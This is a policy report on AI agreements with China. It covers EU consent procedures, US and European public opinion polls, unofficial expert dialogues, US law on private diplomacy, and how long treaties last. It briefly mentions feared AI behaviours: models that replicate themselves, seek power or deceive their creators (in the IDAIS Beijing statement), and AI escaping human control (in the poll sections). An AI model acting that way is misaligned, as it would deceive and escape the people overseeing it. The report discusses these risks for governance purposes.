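The European Parliament has already approved one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024. China took no part in negotiating it. The EU signed in September 2024, and the Council of the EU asked for Parliament's consent in July 2025. Two parliamentary committees backed the convention by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The full Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May, 20 months after signing it, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

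This was an easy case. The EU plans to carry out the convention through its AI Act of 2024 and other existing laws, so members were mostly approving rules they had already passed. They also had no rival to worry about.

The legal reasoning matters more for an agreement with China. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) holds that the convention overlaps so much with EU law that only the EU should join, not its member states. That overlap also gave Parliament its veto. However, the convention excludes national security, which remains each state's responsibility. The Council told the Commission not to discuss that subject even at the convention's meetings. The Council also wants to decide afresh, for each future AI agreement, which powers belong to the EU and which to the states.

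### Which AI agreements would need Parliament's consent?

| Model | Does the European Parliament vote? | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| A. Incident channel | Not if it is non-binding. Probably yes if it is binding and creates a joint body or duties under the AI Act | The Council |
| B. Human-involvement pledge | No | Member states, either individually or unanimously in the Council; some national parliaments if it is binding |
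| C. Joint safety testing | Not for a non-binding exchange of methods. Probably yes for a binding programme | The Council; companies, if the tests use their models |
| D. Verified training cap | Yes, on the agreement and again on the law to enforce it | The Council, and perhaps every member state |

The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, so the Commission would have information to share through an incident channel with China. It could not simply forward those reports, because the act protects trade secrets. The Commission also has no authority over incidents involving military systems, so Europe might need two channels, one run by the Commission and one by national governments.

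The training cap would change EU law the most. The AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations but lets companies build them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid training above a tenth of that level. If the cap also covered military projects, the member states would probably have to join alongside the EU, and each would ratify the agreement under its own constitution. Even a small legislature can then hold up an agreement. In October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada for about two weeks.

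Parliament would currently favour the smaller agreements. On 7 October 2026 it called for a tougher policy towards China by 454 votes to 86, with 110 abstentions, but it also wanted to maintain dialogue on global challenges, peace and security, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts China's economic power as ties hit critical point over Ukraine* (2026). Von Ondarza's *A vote on EU-China lays bare shifting divisions* (2026) found that about half of the Social Democrats abstained, while most of the right voted in favour. A binding AI agreement would probably need votes from parties that want to be tougher on Beijing.

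If China sanctioned members of the European Parliament again, Parliament could refuse its consent to a binding AI agreement, but it would have much less control over non-binding talks. In September 2023, while China's earlier sanctions on members were still in force, a vice-president of the European Commission discussed AI with the Chinese government in Beijing.

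## What do Americans and Europeans think of an AI agreement with China?

Most Americans worry about advanced AI and want stricter rules for it, and more of them favor cooperating with China than containing it. That doesn't mean they would support an AI agreement with Beijing, because a voter can fear AI and want Congress to regulate it but still oppose making any promise to Beijing. Commentators often treat these attitudes as a single opinion. Pollsters have rarely asked about such an agreement, but in a survey a few years ago, three-quarters of Americans did not believe China's ruling party would keep one.

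### Fear of AI

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults about AI in late September 2026, as Xi visited Washington. The poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

How frightened the public looks depends on what pollsters ask. In a poll for the news site Politico that month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument, only 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). People can worry about a disaster, or think it possible, without expecting it to happen.

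Quinnipiac also found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would therefore address a more common worry than an agreement about systems escaping control. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from the broadcaster's September poll that most Americans think AI models may act on their own to hurt people.

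### Rules at home

Support for domestic regulation is broad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of respondents would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed this. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow development, and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

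Most Republicans and Democrats support AI safety rules. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed progress, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The question did not specify which rules. The parties differ more on whether the government has done enough. In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats but only 53 percent of Republicans said the government had regulated AI too little (*AI Topline*, 2026).

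These answers concern rules that Congress could write, enforce and repeal without another country's consent. An agreement would also involve a promise to a rival and depend on the rival's conduct.

### Support for an agreement

Pollsters have rarely asked specifically about an AI agreement with China or a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked a related question in late September. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent of the 1,000 registered voters the firm polled opposed companies building such systems. But people who oppose this may not want a treaty to stop it.

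Four other polls give some indication of public opinion. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The Gallup survey asked whom the country should develop AI with. In July the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asked about policy towards China in general (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026).

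| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with other countries on shared AI safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI instead of acting alone (Balara) | 51% | About 60% | About 40% |
| Develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries (Vigers and Lall) | 42% | 58% | 30% |
| Friendly cooperation and engagement with China (Kafura) | 57% | 72% of liberals, 64% of others | 57% outside the MAGA movement, under 40% within it |

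The AI Policy Institute's question is the most detailed, but it is a poor measure of support for an agreement with China. Before answering, people read supporters' case for "coordinating with allies" and opponents' warning that adversaries like China would carry on without restrictions. Some of the 55 percent in favor may therefore have wanted a common front against China, and some of the 26 percent opposed might accept an agreement that restrained China too. The result doesn't show how many people would change sides if China joined.

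The Chicago Council's figures suggest that opposition would come mainly from Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement. These supporters make up 61 percent of Republicans, and 63 percent of them want to limit China's power. Other Republicans mostly favour cooperation, as do Democrats of every kind.

Most American voters want an economic deal with China, but most also oppose selling it AI chips. In May 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns for a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. By 66 percent to 12, they wanted Trump to seek an economic deal with Xi rather than take a hard line. Yet 58 percent would prohibit all AI chip sales to China, including 50 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of Republicans. The sponsor's views probably do not explain this result, because other polls have found similar opposition.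 *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports a March NPR/Chicago Council/Ipsos poll of 1,025 adults, in which seven in ten would stop American companies from selling sensitive technology to China.

In the same poll, some 37 percent of respondents called China a rival of the United States and 21 percent an adversary, while one in five called it a necessary strategic partner and 2 percent an ally. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found people who think a rival can still be a partner in an agreement. Their respondents highly valued American dominance in AI and disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance, but preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern the technology.

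A 2025 University of Maryland survey asked more directly about weapons, and majorities in both parties favored an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Such a treaty would go well beyond the spoken pledge from Shenzhen, so a human-involvement pledge (Model B) may be the easiest of the four model agreements to defend to voters.

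Many Americans want AI development to slow down and also want the United States to stay ahead of China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent would slow or stop development and 69 percent thought it important to keep ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), so at least 46 percent gave both answers. The United States would probably struggle to stay ahead if it slowed down alone, but an agreement that also slowed China could let it do both, provided China kept the agreement.

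### Trust that China would keep it

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, reported in a survey that was online by July 2024 that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential agreements to limit AI development. The share was 82 percent among Republicans and 66 percent among Democrats. Only 4 percent had a great deal of trust.

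The number is a rough guide because the project's summary gives no sample size, and naming the Communist Party probably drew more distrust than "China" would have. Feelings towards China have also improved since, with Americans' average rating on the Chicago Council's scale from 0 to 100 rising from 26 in August 2024 to 39 in July 2026. That is still a cool rating, and warmer feelings are not the same as trust. In May 2026, 16 percent of Americans viewed Xi favourably and 44 percent unfavourably, according to YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026).

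American voters also distrust Chinese companies. In an American Compass poll, 70 percent of voters, including majorities in both parties, said the Communist Party controls both the companies and the military, so helping one can help the other. A senator who backed joint safety testing (Model C) with a Chinese developer would have to answer that objection, even if the developer made only consumer products.

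A voter who expects China to cheat may still want an incident channel, since a phone line is useful even without trust. A verified training cap (Model D) is harder to defend because sceptical voters would demand strict inspections, which would also apply to American data centres.

### How Europeans differ

European polls mostly cover AI and China separately, so they provide even less evidence than American polls about support for an agreement.

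Europeans seem more willing than Americans to work with China. When the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed eleven EU countries in 2023, the most common view was that China was a necessary partner. Few Americans chose a similar option in the NPR poll. But the European survey is more than three years old, and the European Parliament has since called for a tougher policy.

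Americans and Europeans also disagree about who is ahead in AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. French and British respondents saw China as the leader, while just over half of Americans named the United States. The argument that an agreement would throw away a lead over China should therefore be less persuasive in France and Britain than in the United States.

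People in continental Europe are calmer about AI itself than Americans and Britons. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries and found that 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, against 35 percent across the continent, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. They still want rules. In a Eurobarometer survey the European Commission published in 2025, more than four in five EU citizens said AI at work needed careful management.

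British opinion looks more like American opinion. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73 percent of Britons favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, worked with YouGov on the poll. The question concerned British policy, and a British government could halt such work at home without an agreement with China.

If these differences are real, a European government might meet less hostility to an agreement with China, but also less public demand for one.

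### How wording changes the answers

America's New Majority Project tested how mentioning China affects opinion by asking the same people the same question twice. At first, 66 percent preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50 percent but still exceeded support for developing AI as fast as possible, which rose to 33 percent.

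Two polls from September 2026 suggest a similar effect. While 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents accepted safety standards that might slow development, Politico's respondents were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. This comparison is less reliable, because people may like safety standards more than slowing down. Change Research found more support in April, when it polled 2,702 registered voters. Most chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

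All three questions describe a country that restrains itself while its rival does not. An agreement is supposed to prevent that, so none of the questions measures support for mutual limits. Opponents of an agreement would still warn about falling behind, and these results give some idea of how persuasive that warning might be.

The alternative offered in a poll question affects the answers as much as the mention of China does. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 percent to 21. A supporter of Model D could cite the first result and an opponent the second.

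Polls produce very different totals even when they ask a simple question about leadership in AI. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). RAND, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 people in spring 2025 for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), and paid for the survey with its own income and philanthropic gifts. The table compares their results with those of other polls.

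| Poll | What counts as caring about the lead | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US leadership is "extremely" or "very" important | 43% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, plus "somewhat" important | 77% |
| American Compass | Winning the race is very or somewhat important; people could also answer that AI is not a race | About 50% |
| Claims Journal, on Quinnipiac | Staying ahead of China is important | 69% |
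| RAND | At least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 | 72% |
| Vigers and Lall | Having more advanced AI than other countries is important | 79% |

Americans probably did not change their minds between these surveys. Most would like their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Strong feelings are more common among Republicans, 54 percent of whom chose one of the two strongest answers in Pew's survey, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

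### What people have not thought about

Pollsters get answers even from people who have never considered the subject, and many people seem to form an opinion only when asked. When Pew asked whether the United States or China is more advanced in AI, it let people say that the two were equal or that they were not sure, and half chose one of those answers. Only 12 percent said the United States was ahead, far fewer than in the Public First poll.

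Few voters choose candidates based on this subject either. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues, although 27 percent thought it likely to end humanity. In the NPR poll, 42 percent followed news about US–China relations at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy. In a July 2025 survey for National Security Action, a foreign-policy group close to the Democrats, 16 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans put preventing China from becoming the dominant world power among their top five foreign-policy goals (*American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China*).

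People with weak opinions often follow politicians they trust, but the parties have not yet given them a clear position to follow on AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, voters said Democrats would handle AI better, by 51 percent to 46 (Fox News 2026). By September, Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). If one party made opposing an AI agreement part of its programme, the modest partisan gaps on AI safety could widen quickly.

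Trump's turn towards Beijing shows how hard it is to measure a leader's influence. Republicans' average rating of China rose from 20 in 2024 to 31 in 2026, which could mean that they followed the president. But Democrats and independents, who had less reason to follow Trump, warmed by even more. Most MAGA Republicans still want to limit China's power, so the president's most loyal supporters have been slower to accept the new policy than the rest of the country. (Researchers have also run experiments on whether voters accept peace offers more readily from hawks.)

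Polls measure broad preferences better than they predict a vote on a specific agreement. Americans have backed AI safety rules by wide margins in polls that used many wordings and had sponsors with different aims, so a legislator can rely on that finding. No one knows how Americans would react to a signed agreement after months of television advertising.

### What a legislator could take from this

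A member of Congress who voted to fund an incident channel (Model A) would run little political risk. Few voters would notice. Most already think that the Trump administration and Congress do not take AI risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Voting for Model D would be much politically riskier for a senator. Although 86 percent of people want safety standards, that support would do little to protect a senator from an opponent who said that the cap restricted American companies while China cheated. The polls suggest that appeals to the fear of falling behind and to distrust of Beijing would both persuade people. Republicans would be most at risk because they must first win primaries in which MAGA supporters have a large say. A treaty would still need some Republican votes, since it requires 67 and Democrats alone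 cannot supply them.

A legislator would want to know how firm public support is, even though high support would not settle whether an agreement is legitimate. A better poll would describe realistic terms: both countries stop at the same limit, foreign inspectors enter American data centres, and the United States may leave if China violates the agreement. If only half of the sample were told about the inspectors, comparing the two halves would show how much that clause reduces support.

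## Who oversees unofficial AI talks with Chinese experts?

Since 2019, private experts have discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival states. Officials sometimes attend in a private capacity. No American agency has to approve the meetings or receive a report on them. Members of Congress can ask the administration what it has promised Beijing, but they have no similar claim to answers from the private experts. The organisers choose the participants and topics, and donors decide whether to fund another round.

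### The main AI dialogues

A think tank or university in each country usually assembles a delegation of academics, former officials and sometimes company staff. Many meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. Brookings, a Washington think tank, applied the rule to a July 2026 forum on AI cooperation, according to its *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

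Brookings also runs one of the oldest AI dialogues with China, together with a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. At a public event transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Tsinghua's Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings proposed the project after a July 2019 conference in Beijing. The first round took place that October, and the two sides had held 14 by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, was leading the American delegation by 2025.

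The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, funded the talks. At the public event, just after Kahl had stressed that Brookings was independent, Forrest traced the project to a conversation with "a very senior leader" and promoted his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". Forrest's fortune comes from iron ore, which his company sells mostly to China. There is no evidence that this affected the talks, but a sceptical senator would want to know about it.

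In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the delegations had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight and must comply with the laws of war. The delegations also compared their governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to write shared ones, and published a glossary that August.

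The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) mainly involve senior scientists. The Safe AI Forum runs them and began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

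| Meeting | What the statement called for | Contact with policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Held just before the first AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can replicate itself, seek power or deceive its creators, or that helps build weapons of mass destruction | Senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" |
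| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees for advanced AI, research on verification | A group that included a former Irish president |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, and limits on AI behaviour that others can verify | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

The scientists presented their proposals to Chinese officials twice, but IDAIS's accounts mention no similar meeting with serving American officials. The word "unofficial" also fits the signatories only loosely. An Anthropic researcher signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, and two people from a research institute under China's industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the Beijing statement. No one signed the Shanghai statement for the academy, which the US government had put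 on its Entity List four months earlier.

Less is public about the meetings that the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, holds between American and Chinese AI experts. Their convener, Scott Singer, argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two governments should discuss how to test models for extreme risks, but should withhold specialised biological knowledge and the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data. He also rejected any trade of chips for safety promises.

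### Pugwash and the missile defence treaty

The best-documented precedent is the Pugwash conferences. They are named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in July 1957. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

At a later conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both superpowers less safe. If one side built interceptors, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet participants were sceptical because defending one's own cities seemed harmless. The discussion continued at further conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let each side defend only two sites.

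The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists absorbed the argument at these meetings and helped persuade their own government. There is good evidence of who made the argument and who heard it, but weaker evidence of why Moscow changed its mind. Soviet leaders also heard the argument through official channels. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained it in person to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, and Kosygin still rejected it. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly backed an American missile defence system, which gave Moscow a practical reason to want limits. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to negotiate, but nobody can show that it depended on them.

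The treaty then went to the Senate, which approved it by 88 votes to 2. Senators could examine the text and reject it, wherever the idea had come from.

### Can officials simply ignore them?

Critics of unofficial, or "track-two", dialogues object that nobody elected the participants. Private donors or AI companies pay for some of them to attend, and their Chinese counterparts answer to the state. A Chinese professor who contradicted Beijing at such a meeting would risk their career, whereas an American professor is free to contradict the White House. The Chinese delegation can therefore deliver an official message and observe the reaction, while the Americans speak only for themselves.

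In April 2026 three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing, where they met officials privately and presented what *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) calls "the American case" on AI that escapes human control. They made clear that they did not represent the US government. But one had served on the National Security Council staff and another had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon centre, so a Chinese official might well have taken their views as a guide to Washington's.

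Defenders reply that unofficial experts cannot commit anyone. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, says that governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away from the results. He adds that officials rely on outside experts because they have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. This second point weakens the first, because officials who lack the time to study a proposal are badly placed to judge it, even though they are free to reject it.

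The reply matters most when unofficial wording becomes official, and the clearest case is the 2024 promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Brookings published the principle seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima, and Kahl later said he was proud that they had "endorsed this principle". The principle was already American policy, so Washington did not learn it from the dialogue. Any influence was probably on Beijing, which could see from the talks that Americans would welcome the promise. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed such an influence.

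Other claims of influence are harder to check. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a source for their policies. Zhang helped found the dialogues and doesn't name a particular rule in the quoted remark.

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 suggests that officials can adopt an idea but skip the expert work proposed to go with it. In the Tsinghua collection that June, Sun Chenghao had proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and thought track-two experts could first work out which systems to include. Trump and Xi extended the principle to what Bessent called "major military actions", without a published definition.

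The defenders are right about formal authority, because presidents made these promises and can be held accountable for them. But unofficial experts can still influence which ideas reach a president, and voters cannot see which ideas those experts considered and dropped. The Lima promise also took effect without the kind of vote that the 1972 treaty needed, although anyone could have read the principle beforehand because Brookings had published it.

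### What the law forbids

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for Americans to deal with a foreign government without US authorization if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US government measures. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Philadelphia Quaker, went to France on a private peace mission. The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

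Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. The first was against a Kentucky farmer over a newspaper article, and the second was against a merchant who had written to Mexico's president about a railway project. In 1964 a federal judge doubted that the act's wording was clear enough to be constitutional. A prosecution would also raise free-speech objections, and each party has an interest in not enforcing the act because its own members meet foreign leaders when the party is out of power.

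An expert who urged Chinese officials to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would face little legal risk, because that is American policy too. Advising Beijing on how to resist US export controls would come closer to the conduct the act describes, though prosecution would still be unlikely.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 is a more realistic concern. It requires people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. The principal can be a foreign company or foundation as well as a government. Meeting Chinese experts in Geneva does not trigger the act, but lobbying Congress afterwards at their request could. The act exempts academic and scientific work, but the department does not apply the exemption to political activity.

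In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that had commented on American AI policy and co-hosted a conference in San Francisco. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes his letter, which treats foreign financing as one ground for registration as a foreign agent. That reading is too broad, because the statute's words about financing describe a middleman who passes on a foreign principal's wishes, and an agent must still act at someone's order, request or direction. A foreign grant alone therefore doesn't require an American think tank to register.

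Criminal cases have also become less likely. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

### Attention from Congress

No congressional inquiry into the AI dialogues has come to light, but two letters from 2026 raise related concerns about foreign influence. In April John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the United States Heartland China Association, an exchange group, for assurances that it was not an unregistered Chinese agent, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel probes Heartland China for potential CCP influence ops*. In July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked campaigns against American data centres and AI policy. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), does not mention expert dialogues.

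The Pugwash conferences drew more attention, and in 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a critical analysis that treated them as an opening for Soviet propaganda. A well-known AI dialogue could draw similar criticism.

Semafor asked three senators about the official talks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Republican James Lankford supported dialogue and Democrat Andy Kim was open to it, but Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, feared that it would lead to the theft of intellectual property. In a letter released by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026), Senator Jim Banks suggested that it is worth asking Beijing to match any security policy that would serve American interests even if China cheated. Members of Congress could apply this test to unofficial proposals as well. Human control of nuclear weapons passes easily, while a cap on AI training would probably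 fail.

An incident that spring showed why Blumenthal might worry. At a closed meeting that Carnegie hosted in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, the model that had alarmed both governments, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says the request alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

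Both sides of the debate can cite this story. The Chinese participant apparently tried to use a safety meeting to obtain one of the most sensitive American models, but Anthropic protected it and the White House found out. The public learned of the request only because someone told a journalist.

### Practical remedies

A dialogue can keep its discussions private and still publish a good deal. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, held a meeting on the digital economy in Beijing with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. The discussions were off the record, but the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains the text both sides accepted and lists both delegations.

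Organisers of AI dialogues could all name their participants and funders. Readers could then see whether a company's employee had argued for rules that suited the company. The risk would fall mainly on scientists of Chinese descent, many of whom already fear investigation, because a hostile reader could treat attendance as evidence of disloyalty. Organisers would also have to relax the part of the Chatham House rule that keeps participants' names secret.

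Private briefings for senior Republicans and Democrats on the foreign affairs committees would do more for democratic consent, because legislators could object before an idea became official policy. Congress could make briefings a condition of federal grants, but privately funded organisers would have to offer them voluntarily. Some Chinese participants might say less if they expected their remarks to reach Congress.

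Organisers could also publish a fuller record after two or three years. The delay would protect frank discussion, and the record would let researchers test claims about the talks' influence. But it would often come too late for legislators, as it would have with the nuclear principle.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, wants more technical experts in unofficial talks and a key role for the national laboratories. Laboratory staff work under federal security rules, so the government would know more about what participants shared. It would also find it harder to deny any connection with what they said.

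The most useful disclosure would come from the government. When the State Department reports an AI commitment to Congress, it could identify any unofficial text the negotiators used. Experts could keep talking in private, but officials who adopted their ideas would have to explain why.

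## Do agreements made without the legislature last?

The promises that Trump and Xi made about AI in 2026 have no stronger legal basis than the Geneva talks, which lapsed when the Biden administration left office. Agreements approved by the Senate seem to last longer on average than others. But a Senate vote does not stop a later president from withdrawing, and the Senate never voted on two of Washington's oldest agreements with Moscow.

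### Why a vote might strengthen a promise

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who publicly threaten another country in a military crisis and then back down face an "audience cost", because their own citizens think less of them. Democratic leaders have more to lose this way, so a rival has more reason to believe them. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin made a related argument about agreements. Legislators who vote for an agreement take a public position, so it would be awkward for them to obstruct it later. Their vote also shows the other government what the country is willing to carry out.

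The effort of winning a vote may also signal that a president intends to keep an agreement, since one who expected to abandon it would be unlikely to spend months persuading 67 senators to support it. Foreign governments seem to reason this way. Martin notes that American allies have sometimes asked Washington to turn old executive agreements into treaties.

The evidence for audience costs is mixed. When Michael Tomz (2007) described an invented crisis to a sample of Americans, they judged a president who threatened force and backed down more harshly than one who stayed out. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) looked at real crises and found that leaders seldom make such clear threats, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency.

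Audience costs are also weakest after a change of government, when an agreement is most at risk. A new president who campaigned against a predecessor's promise can please voters by breaking it. Trump attacked the Iran nuclear deal throughout the 2016 campaign and said he would leave the Paris climate agreement, and as president he withdrew from both.

### What the statistics show

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared how long Article II treaties and congressional-executive agreements last, using US agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off Treaties in Force, a list the State Department usually publishes every year. The study could include agreements that were still in force because it used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an ongoing agreement will end in the next year.

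Treaties were less likely to drop off the list in any given year, even after Nyarko accounted for other differences, such as which president made the agreement. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Cambridge University Press's summary of the article, compares a treaty to a "pinky promise".

In a reply, Koremenos (2019) describes time on the list as a proxy for durability. The proxy is imperfect because two governments can ignore an agreement for years without removing it from the list, and an agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose. Measuring compliance directly would be even harder, because nobody has a good way to compare a breach of a tax treaty with a breach of a nuclear treaty.

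In *Treaties' End* (2008), Hathaway argued that agreements approved by both houses of Congress are more reliable than treaties. They rarely need a second law before they take effect, courts can often enforce them more easily, and Congress can put stricter limits on a president's power to withdraw. Hathaway would use them for nearly everything that now goes to the Senate as a treaty.

Nyarko's result does little to refute Hathaway, because the two mostly discuss different agreements. Hathaway recommends only agreements that Congress approves after the president has negotiated them, and says that approval in advance is not equivalent. She found only a few agreements that Congress had approved afterward. Most of the agreements that Nyarko compared with treaties therefore probably rested on older statutes, so the study provides little evidence about a deal like NAFTA, which both houses voted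 on, and even less about non-binding instruments, which are not on the list.

Scholars also dispute Hathaway's point about withdrawal. Koremenos found in earlier work that about 70 percent of a sample of agreements registered with the United Nations contain a withdrawal clause. A president could use such a clause however the agreement was approved.

#### The selection problem

It is hard to tell whether the Senate's vote makes treaties last, because presidents do not choose the form of an agreement at random. Treaties and executive agreements tend to cover different subjects, which explains part of the difference in how long they last. Hathaway notes that the United States mainly uses treaties for extradition, taxation, investment and commerce, while it usually handles debt relief for developing countries by executive agreement. Debt agreements end when the debt is paid, unlike extradition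 treaties, which have no natural end.

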